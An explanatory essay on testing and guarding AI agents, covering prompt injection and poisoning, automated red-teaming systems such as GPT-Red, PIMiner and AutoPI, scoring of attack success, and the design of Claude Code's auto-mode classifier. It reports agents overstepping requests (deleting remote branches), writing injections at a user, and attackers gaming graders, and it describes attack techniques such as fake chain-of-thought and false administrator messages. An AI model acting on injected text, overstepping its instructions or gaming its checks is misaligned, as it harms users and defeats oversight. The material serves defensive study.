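# Automated red-teaming and AI monitoring of AI agents: what each detects and how they are combined

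## AI agents, the attacks on them and how detection is scored

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account, over many steps. Agents now read mail, write and run code and book travel for their users, and much of what they read comes from strangers. Developers can test an agent's safety before release by having another AI system attack it, which is called automated red-teaming. They can also have an AI system watch the agent at work and flag or block actions that look harmful, which is called monitoring. A third approach is to limit what the agent can do, so that a mistake or a successful attack causes less damage. These approaches catch different things, and their scores look alike but often aren't comparable.

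### One task, followed through its tool calls

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The model carries out the request through a series of tool calls, each a single action, such as opening the mail page, reading the recent messages, opening the settings, typing the reply and saving it. Each call returns a result, usually text or a screenshot, which the model reads before choosing the next call. This repeats until the model gives its final answer.

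An agent that reads a user's inbox takes in text from outsiders, since anyone who knows the user's address can email them. The agent also clicks, types and sends, and some of these actions cannot be undone.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows how text at the first point can take over the second. OpenAI had trained an AI attacker against the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker wrote an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it found the email in the inbox, followed the instructions and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

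*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes agent hijacking to the way current agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and task data into one input. That input does not reliably mark who wrote which part.

### Injection, poisoning and overstepping

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. In direct injection, the person typing to the model supplies that text. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, passed on an early example from Riley Goodside, who asked the model GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence itself ordered the model to ignore the directions above it and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. (The name is a little older: Willison credits another user with coining it four months earlier.)

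In indirect injection, the injected text sits in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or an email, and the user has no part in the attack. The resignation email is an example. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea, and CAISI calls the version aimed at agents "agent hijacking". The attacker may want a tool call that the user never asked for or, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo*, a legitimate call with altered details, such as one that pays the right bill into the wrong account. I expect the altered call to be harder to spot in a log, because the user did request a payment.

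Poisoning means planting harmful content in a system's training data, memory, reference documents or tool descriptions. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and poisoning the training data is one way to create one. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might write sound code except when a request contains a certain phrase.

Poisoning sometimes overlaps with injection. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a policy brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, says that poisoning happens during training and hijacking during deployment. This distinction works for training data but not for memory, which can be poisoned during deployment. Greshake and colleagues noted that an injection could persist across sessions if the model copied it into memory. An email containing malicious instructions is an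 injection when an agent reads it once. If the agent saves the text to memory and rereads it every morning, perhaps long after the original email is gone, it is also poisoning.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may misjudge what an action will affect, such as by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It may have read an injection, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project, and the agent moved to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

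Such a case involves no hostile text, so a filter that scans incoming content can't detect it, and a red-teamer that only writes injections will never produce it. Willison also treats accidents and injection as separate safety problems, and worries more about injection. That ranking makes sense for an agent that reads mail from strangers, but it is less obviously right for one that only handles its owner's files.

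### Red teams, blue teams and when they work

The colours in "red team" and "blue team" come from Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US military in the 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Computer security later adopted the terms. A red team breaks into an organisation's systems with its permission and reports how, while a blue team defends them. An automated red-teamer is an AI system that searches for inputs that make another AI system fail. A monitor has the blue team's defensive role and reviews an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions.

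Red-teamers and monitors work at different times. A red-teamer tests a system before release or between releases. It can fail ten thousand times and use up only computing time, and its operators know which cases are attacks because the red-teamer wrote them. Developers use the successful attacks to fix the system. After the red-teamer for its Atlas browser agent found a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and shipped it to users.

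A monitor checks live work. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, checks riskier tool calls before they run. Nobody has labelled these cases in advance, and every error affects someone, because the monitor has either let damage through or interrupted innocent work. But live work shows what users and attackers actually do, including things no tester thought of.

### Four measures and one invented table

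Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks, testers have planted an injection in 400 of them, and a monitor reviews every task. These counts are invented.

| What happens in the task | Tasks | Monitor flags it | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the planted text | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Agent ignores the planted text | 300 | 6 | 294 |
| No planted text, harmless work | 9,600 | 192 | 9,408 |
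| Total | 10,000 | 278 | 9,722 |

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of scenarios, in which the attacker achieves their goal. In this example, 100 of 400 attacks succeed against the agent alone, a rate of 25%. If the monitor blocks everything it flags, only 20 succeed and the rate falls to 5%.

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag, here 20 out of 100 (20%). The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900 (2%). Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 80 out of 278 (about 29%). The monitor raises more false alarms than true ones, even with a false alarm rate of only 2%, because harmless tasks are much more common. If the agent did harm in 10 tasks instead of 100 and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about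 4%.

These scores depend on what counts as a harmful case. In the table, the 300 tasks in which the agent ignored the planted text count as harmless, which is fair to a monitor that judges actions. If the same monitor, with the same output, is scored as a detector of planted text, it missed 314 of the 400 tasks that contained it, a miss rate of 78.5%.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

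If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 392.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study that compared two ways of getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method that scored 89% drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the other method drew only one. Repeated attempts alone can account for much of a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat harmful requests without any attack, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its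 answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though under a different judge.

An attack success rate per attempt cannot be compared with a rate per scenario. A rate per attempt divides successes by attempts. A rate per scenario usually counts a scenario as broken if any attempt worked, so it rises with the number of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a rate of 0.5%, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

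The formula makes the comparison possible only if the odds for each scenario are known. CAISI tried attacks with five malicious goals and measured an average success rate of 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. With 57% and k = 25, the formula predicts near certainty. The gap probably arises because attacks succeed almost every time for some goals and almost never for others, where repetition helps little. For example, if one scenario has a 50% chance of success per attempt and another has none, their average is 25%. The formula then predicts 94% after ten attempts, while the true average is about 50%. Attempts also may not be independent. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, and one who resends near copies of a bad idea does worse.

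A person, or more often a model, then has to judge whether an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both actually fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. Definitions of success also vary. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it, which is a stricter test than whether the harmful action took place.

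### Early work and what replaced it

At first people wrote the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 of them. Earlier the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had automated the process. One language model writes test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Half a million questions to a DeepMind chatbot drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Training the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards questions that draw offensive replies, raised the rate above 40% but made the questions repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible".

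Attackers that target agents with tools, including the one in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), have superseded that chatbot test, but the repetition problem has persisted. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a red-teamer that tries 34 catalogued injection techniques and revises the attempts that fail. It reports both how many of the techniques succeed and how often attacks on the target succeed.

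Most work before Greshake and colleagues' paper assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated indirect injection, in which the attack arrives in content from elsewhere, against Bing's chatbot and code-completion tools. They also listed the ways such content can reach a model, including web pages retrieved by a search, emails, code repositories and text that a user copies and pastes. The concept still holds, but contests against newer agents have replaced those demonstrations as evidence about current systems. The security company Gray Swan held one such contest, described by Dziemian and colleagues, six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

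*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the field a common test. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a bank and a travel agency, and combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. After each run, code checks the state of the environment, for example whether the money moved, so an injection that fools the agent cannot also corrupt the scoring. Fewer than 25% of the attacks succeeded against the best agents of 2024, and adding a detector cut that to 8%.

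Debenedetti and colleagues meant AgentDojo to gain new attacks written against each new defence. Many later evaluations instead replayed its stock injections unchanged against every system. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the tasks in current benchmarks are mostly static. An adaptive attacker, who sees how the defence responds and changes the attack, can get very different results. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for one Claude model, the attack success rate on AgentDojo's office tasks rose from 11% to 81%. Ma and colleagues have now automated that step with AutoDojo, which keeps AgentDojo's simulated worlds and has a language model rewrite the injections for each agent and defence, guided only by which earlier attempts worked.

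## The case for automated red-teaming before release

Finding attacks by hand takes skilled people a long time. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the manual search "slow and inefficient", especially while models keep changing, and built an automated attacker to probe its Gemini models. According to OpenAI, human exercises produce good examples of successful attacks, but too few and with too little variety to teach a model to resist attacks in general. A model trained on a small set of attacks learns to resist those but remains vulnerable to others.

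Supporters of automated red-teaming argue that machines can search for failures at a volume no team of people could match. They also argue that each failure found before release takes little work to repair. Every copy of a model runs on the same weights, the numbers that training sets, so a developer who trains a weakness away removes it from every copy. A monitor, by contrast, has to catch the same failure each time it occurs.

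Before the current systems existed, OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that it hoped stronger AI would find model mistakes at scale, for both training and evaluation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The effort has since grown very large. Before releasing its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request.

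### What GPT-Red can see and change

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is the most ambitious automated red-teamer any developer has documented. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, then its best model, to attack other models. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders use GPT-Red.

GPT-Red works under a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change. It may alter a single tool response, such as one search result or the body of one email, or a few files that carry no special authority, such as a downloaded market report. It may not alter files that hold the user's standing instructions or rewrite the agent's tools. Its goals include getting the agent to send out simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

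The automated attacker usually is given the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. Its access to the target is restricted to a limited number of trial runs. After a trial, it sometimes gets a full record of what the target did, and often the probability the target assigned to each piece of text. A stranger who emails someone's assistant would get little or none of that feedback.

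Programs and language-model judges check that each attack stays within the limits. Without those checks, a model being trained to attack might earn its reward in the easiest way available, for instance by editing a part of the agent's environment that no outsider controls. Its attacks would then have a high success rate but be useless as training data.

Some attacks pass the checks even though they have little to do with security. In one exercise, the target was told never to output symbols or pictograms. An attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring code counted the reply as a breach. OpenAI lists such edge cases among its attackers' common tricks. They expose an ambiguous rule or an imprecise grader.

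### Drafting and testing an attack

GPT-Red works much like a human tester. It writes a draft attack to a file and calls a tool that places the draft at the agreed spot, runs the target from there, and returns a record of what the target did, along with feedback from judge models. GPT-Red then edits the file and tries again, or writes a short program that tests many variants at once. It submits one final attack when it judges the draft good enough or runs out of time.

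OpenAI measured how much an attacker model with no red-teaming training gains from seeing the result of each attack before writing the next. With the same number of queries to the target, the model broke more test cases when it saw these results than when it wrote its attacks independently, and the advantage grew as the number of queries increased.

### The self-play loop

Self-play means training an attacker and a defender against each other, so that each sets the other harder problems. OpenAI builds the practice scenarios from ordinary tasks that it already uses to train agents, such as browsing, reading mail and calendars, and writing code. One round runs as follows:

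1. The training program picks a task, a defender model, a place to insert the attack and a goal for the attacker.
2. GPT-Red drafts, tests and revises, then submits its final attack. The trial runs don't count towards its score.
3. Automatic checks examine the attack. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
4. The program inserts a valid attack and lets the defender carry on from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task.
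6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models, so that whatever earned a reward becomes more likely.

The defender has to finish the task because a model that refused everything would otherwise win every round.

OpenAI studied the loop in smaller controlled runs. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new trick and dipped once the defender learned to resist it. Early in training, the attacker used crude orders to ignore earlier instructions. It later developed more complex attacks, including the "fake chain-of-thought", planted text that imitates the target's written reasoning so that the target treats it as its own. Later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking the earlier defenders, so the attacker was not merely forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones.

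In these runs, defenders also trained against one of three attackers: one that never learned, the same attacker with the ability to test its drafts, or one that learned through self-play. Defenders that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is the cleanest evidence for the method, because the runs differed mainly in the attacker.

### Why one defender is not enough

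When OpenAI ran self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. In the 2022 chatbot test, most of the trained attacker's questions likewise came to contain the same word. Once an attacker with one opponent finds an attack that works, it has no incentive to try others.

OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders at once, including models that are highly robust to different kinds of attack. A single trick that beats them all is hard to find, so the attacker gets more reward by targeting each defender's particular weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one defender did not always work on the other eight, which suggests the attacker had tailored them.

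Variety in the attacks also matters to the defender, because the next production model is trained on GPT-Red's attacks and can't learn to resist an attack missing from that data.

### GPT-Red against people, GPT-5.5 and a vending machine

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt injection contest held in 2025. It rebuilt the scenarios in-house, removed the attacks that people had written and had its own models write new ones, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red, which had not trained on these scenarios or goals, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios. OpenAI puts the human figure at 13%.

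Much of that gap comes from being able to test draft attacks on the target. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did considerably better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red had also trained against earlier OpenAI models, so it was familiar with this family of targets, although the scenarios were new to it.

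Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, calls it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This skill is only part of red-teaming, and OpenAI warns that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never considers. OpenAI also has GPT-Red search for variations on attacks that people devised.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to extract private data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. Both could use what they learned in one scenario in the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though OpenAI ran each attacker three times.

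The vending machine in OpenAI's office was a more realistic target. An agent built by Andon Labs runs it as a small business, talking to customers on Slack, tracking stock, setting prices and ordering products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise in, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red disguised its attack as a message from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards went into testing.

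The vending machine case shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system, but it involved only one agent, and GPT-Red had a simulation that closely matched it. An outside attacker without such a simulation might have to practise on the real machine, where somebody could notice the attempts.

### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors to train several earlier models. It then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, which differed in who wrote the attacks and whether the attacker could respond to GPT-5.6's behaviour.

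| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks in the 2025 contest scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Attacks and settings kept out of training | GPT-Red | No | Resists more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the set |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | An attacker that specialised in them | No | Resists 95.9% (GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%) |
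| Original attacks from the 2025 contest | People | No | No genuine success |

The figure of under 4% is a rate per attempt, while the 84% against GPT-5.1 is a rate per scenario, so they can't be compared directly. Successive models can be compared fairly within the same exercise, where OpenAI found that GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. The exercise left out the extra safeguards around the model in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

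GPT-5.6 might have improved on GPT-5.1 even without GPT-Red, since the two models differ in many ways. OpenAI did not publish a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so how much of the gain came from GPT-Red is unknown. The attacks probably contributed, given the controlled self-play runs and an earlier OpenAI experiment on one small model, GPT-5-Mini. Training that model against freshly generated attacks raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

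A model can also look safer by doing less. For example, an agent that refuses to open email is hard to attack through email. OpenAI tested for this and reports that ordinary capabilities did not decline and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content, succeed more often. The gap persists in GPT-6 Sol, a later model. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect. One likely reason for the gap is that an agent has to use a stranger's text to do its job while ignoring any instructions in it. The indirect figure matters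 more for anyone who lets an agent read their email.

### The attacker that trained the model also tested it

GPT-Red helped to train GPT-5.6 and then generated many of the attacks used to test it. A model trained this way might learn to recognise one attacker's typical attacks but remain vulnerable to other attackers, in which case high test scores would be a poor guide to its security.

To test whether GPT-5.6's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks and settings, OpenAI kept some material out of training. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out set, and 89% in the set where it did best. Its resistance therefore carried over, though far from completely,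 since close to half of the attacks in the worst set may still have worked. OpenAI deliberately chose strong attacks, and it warns that labelling and scoring errors keep some scores below 100% for any model.

The results on human-written attacks answer the objection better, because GPT-Red had no part in writing those attacks. When OpenAI replayed the attacks from the 2025 contest, one was scored as a success, and a person who inspected it found a grading error. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people try to break each other's defences.

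But the people who wrote those attacks were targeting other models and never saw GPT-5.6. GPT-Red was the only attacker in the tests that could adapt to GPT-5.6. The results make it unlikely that GPT-5.6 merely memorised GPT-Red's style, but they don't show how it would do against an adaptive attacker built by someone else. Published defences have often done badly when researchers adapted their attacks to them.

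### Searching without a trained attacker

Few organisations can afford to train an attacker on GPT-Red's scale. Cheaper methods use one of two kinds of attacker. A trained attacker is a model trained with reinforcement learning to write better attacks from the start. A search-based attacker is an ordinary language model that drafts, tests and revises its attempts during the attack. GPT-Red combines the two, since OpenAI trained it to search well.

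PISmith (2026) trains a separate attacker for each target. According to *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), such training usually takes tens of thousands of queries to the target. MUZZLE (2026), which attacks web agents, searches for attacks instead of training an attacker. It also chooses where to place the injection, which most test sets fix in advance.

Wang and colleagues argue that search has lagged behind training because it starts from scratch on every new case. Their system, PIMiner, builds a library with one text file for each attack strategy. Each file records when the strategy works, when it fails and what successful examples looked like. For each new scenario, one model picks the three most relevant files. A second model drafts an attack and revises it up to ten times, using those files and a summary of what has worked so far on the same target. A third model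 then reads the results and updates the library.

PIMiner therefore doesn't need to change a model's weights, but it does need practice to build the library. The practice covered two sets of scenarios and four target models. Querying those targets cost about $20, excluding the subscription for the attacking model.

With the finished library and ten attempts per scenario, PIMiner succeeded in 61.9% of scenarios from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.1, 76.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AgentDojo, the rates were 53.3%, 86.7% and 40.0%, respectively. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in only one of the 21 contest scenarios (4.8%) and one of the 30 AgentDojo scenarios (3.3%). Both test sets were small, and all four models have since had successors.

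Against GPT-5.1, a model with a folder of notes got most of the way to GPT-Red's 84% success rate, which took OpenAI one of its largest training runs to achieve. The scenarios overlap, but the selection and the number of attempts differ, so the two figures can't be used to rank the attackers.

On AgentDojo, PIMiner did better than PISmith against GPT-5-nano (53% versus 38%), but worse against GPT-4.1-nano (63% versus 81%) and slightly worse against GPT-4o-mini (73% versus 78%). Wang and colleagues took PISmith's figures from its own paper rather than rerunning it. The notes clearly help, since the average success rate fell by 18 to 20 percentage points without the library and the running summary. They also helped other companies' models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using an older search method, went from 14% to 52% against GPT-4o-mini when given the library.

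### Counting the kinds of attack that work

All of these systems try to maximize the success rate of their attacks. Damianakis and Psounis argue that this measure is incomplete, because a red-teamer can score highly by using one good trick everywhere. If the successful attacks then become training data, the next model learns to resist that trick and little else.

In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to a single type of technique. The restricted attacker did better, presumably because the unrestricted one had never explored that technique thoroughly. In another group's experiment, adding attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic trained early versions of a Claude model to recognise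 injections in tool results and found that these versions were more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted in.

AutoPI, the red-teamer that Damianakis and Psounis built in response, divides the 34 techniques in its catalogue into 132 finer variants. For each scenario, a language model writes one short injection per variant. A judge model diagnoses each failure to guide a rewrite that uses the same technique. AutoPI can also repeatedly refine a single known attack instead of using the catalogue. Neither version involves training.

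The experiments compared both versions with PIMiner and with Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in AgentDojo's scenarios. Success rates were measured with every attacker held to the same maximum computing budget, but the counts of techniques for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs.

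| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the catalogue | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker with the highest success rate was a poor guide to which techniques work against the target. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. A developer who used only that attacker would learn that the target is easy to break but would miss about a third of the techniques that work.

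Searching through a catalogue and then scoring by the same catalogue is circular. Damianakis and Psounis had separate models label every successful attack without knowing which system wrote it. When they compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of textual variety that ignores the catalogue, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI in some comparisons. AutoPI does seem to find more kinds of attack, but its lead is smaller than the headline count suggests.

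The experience of OpenAI and others makes it plausible that training on more varied attacks produces a safer model. This still needs a direct test with AutoPI, because Damianakis and Psounis did not train any defender on its attacks.

Attack methods are harder to compare on stronger targets because few attacks succeed. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, and PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke 5 each. A stock injection, tried once per scenario, broke 4. Hundreds of adaptive attempts per scenario therefore broke at most two more scenarios than a single fixed attempt. Haiku 5.5 may be hard to break, or these attackers may be too weak to tell. Testing with GPT-Red might settle the question, but it is not available to outsiders.

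### Red-teaming tools run by agents

Companies that don't build models can also automate their testing. Open toolkits such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak contain more attacks than most operators know how to use. Some newer products therefore use an AI agent to run the toolkit. The operator describes a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses attacks, runs them, scores the results and writes a report.

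Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a red-teaming agent from the security company Dreadnode. A single operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, and 85% of them succeeded. The attacks sought harmful or biased answers from a chatbot, so the success rate does not apply to agents with tools. Llama Scout is also a mid-sized model from April 2025. A full assessment takes days, and Dreadnode has not formally compared its agent with expert human testers.

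The red-teaming agent sometimes refused the operator's requests because its underlying model judged them harmful. Dreadnode therefore used the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge. A developer who tests with a more cautious model may get few results on the most dangerous subjects, and could mistake that for evidence that the system is safe.

Automated red-teaming can also create a lot of work, because somebody has to decide which of several hundred findings reflect a real risk in the product and which are mistakes by the judge. Help Net Security warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security. A large developer can train its model directly on successful attacks, but a company that rents its model can't retrain it and has to change the agent's tools or instructions, or accept the risk.

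### What this kind of testing can detect

Automated red-teaming is good at finding failures that testers can reproduce under a stated threat model. A successful attack gives developers more concrete evidence than most other methods do, because it comes with the scenario, the injected text and a record of what the agent did. Developers can rerun the attack to confirm the fault, check a repair and test the next model.

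A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that one attacker, with a certain budget and certain permissions, found nothing. PIMiner succeeded in only one scenario in each test set against Claude Opus 4.5, but an attacker with more attempts or better strategies might have succeeded in more.

The threat model also limits what a red-teamer can find. OpenAI chooses where GPT-Red attacks and what goal it pursues. The rules let it alter one tool response or a few files, which excludes attacks that spread across several documents or sit in an agent's memory until a later task. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns of conversation. Testers could also write scenarios without an attacker to check whether an agent is overeager, but these would cover only situations that someone had thought of.

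Rare triggers are also hard to find. If a backdoor makes a model misbehave on one request in a million, ten thousand random tests have about a 1% chance of setting it off. An adaptive red-teamer normally beats random testing because it can learn from near misses, such as when the target hesitates or partly complies, and use them to write its next attempt. But a backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase may produce no near misses to learn from. This is one reason researchers have developed separate auditing agents to look for hidden behaviour.

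Other failures arise only in live use. Users connect tools that did not exist at release, leave agents running for days and give instructions that no tester would have written. The vending machine attack worked because the simulation resembled the real machine, and most deployed agents have no simulation that close. OpenAI now continues its automated red-teaming after release, but those tests still run on scenarios that someone has set up, so detecting a failure in a user's own session requires monitoring that session.

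## The case for AI monitors that watch agents at work

The first argument for AI monitors is that agents fail in ways no test foresees. At OpenAI, an automated loop asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began writing prompt injections aimed at its user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with agents, concludes that effective oversight of agents will require new ways to monitor them after release.

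The usual safeguard in live use is a person who approves each risky action. Supporters of AI monitors argue that people soon stop reading what they approve. A monitor doesn't get tired, and it judges the action the agent is about to take.

### People approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them, which suggests that they do reject proposals when they stop to read them.

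Many users also switch off approval requests, so for them the realistic alternative to an AI monitor is no review at all. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had set rules that automatically approve some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

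Experienced users approve fewer individual actions than beginners but interrupt the agent more often. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Stepping in requires someone to be at the screen, and agents sometimes run unattended. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and left it running until 5 a.m.

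### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, replaces most approval requests with automatic checks, one on what the agent reads and another on what it does.

A probe on Anthropic's servers scans each tool output before it reaches the agent. If a file or web page seems to contain a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. The probe doesn't remove the text, so the agent may still follow the injected instructions.

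When the agent tries to act, Claude Code sorts the action into one of three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user has approved in advance, although auto mode suspends approvals broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control.
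3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate language model that can block the action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic has since added exceptions. According to *Choose a permission mode* in the product's documentation, the classifier also reviews edits to certain sensitive files inside the project, such as the agent's own settings.

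The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't cause a bad decision with a claim such as "the user approved this earlier". It also removes tool outputs so that an injection in a web page never reaches the classifier. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier doesn't receive the file's contents, but it can detect from the user's messages that the user never asked for the upload.

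With this design, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. When Anthropic tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it did worse on overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

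The classifier's instructions require it to judge an action by its actual effects. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must assess the script's contents. It must also decide whether the user authorised the specific action, not just a goal the action might serve. For example, it should treat "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to change anything.

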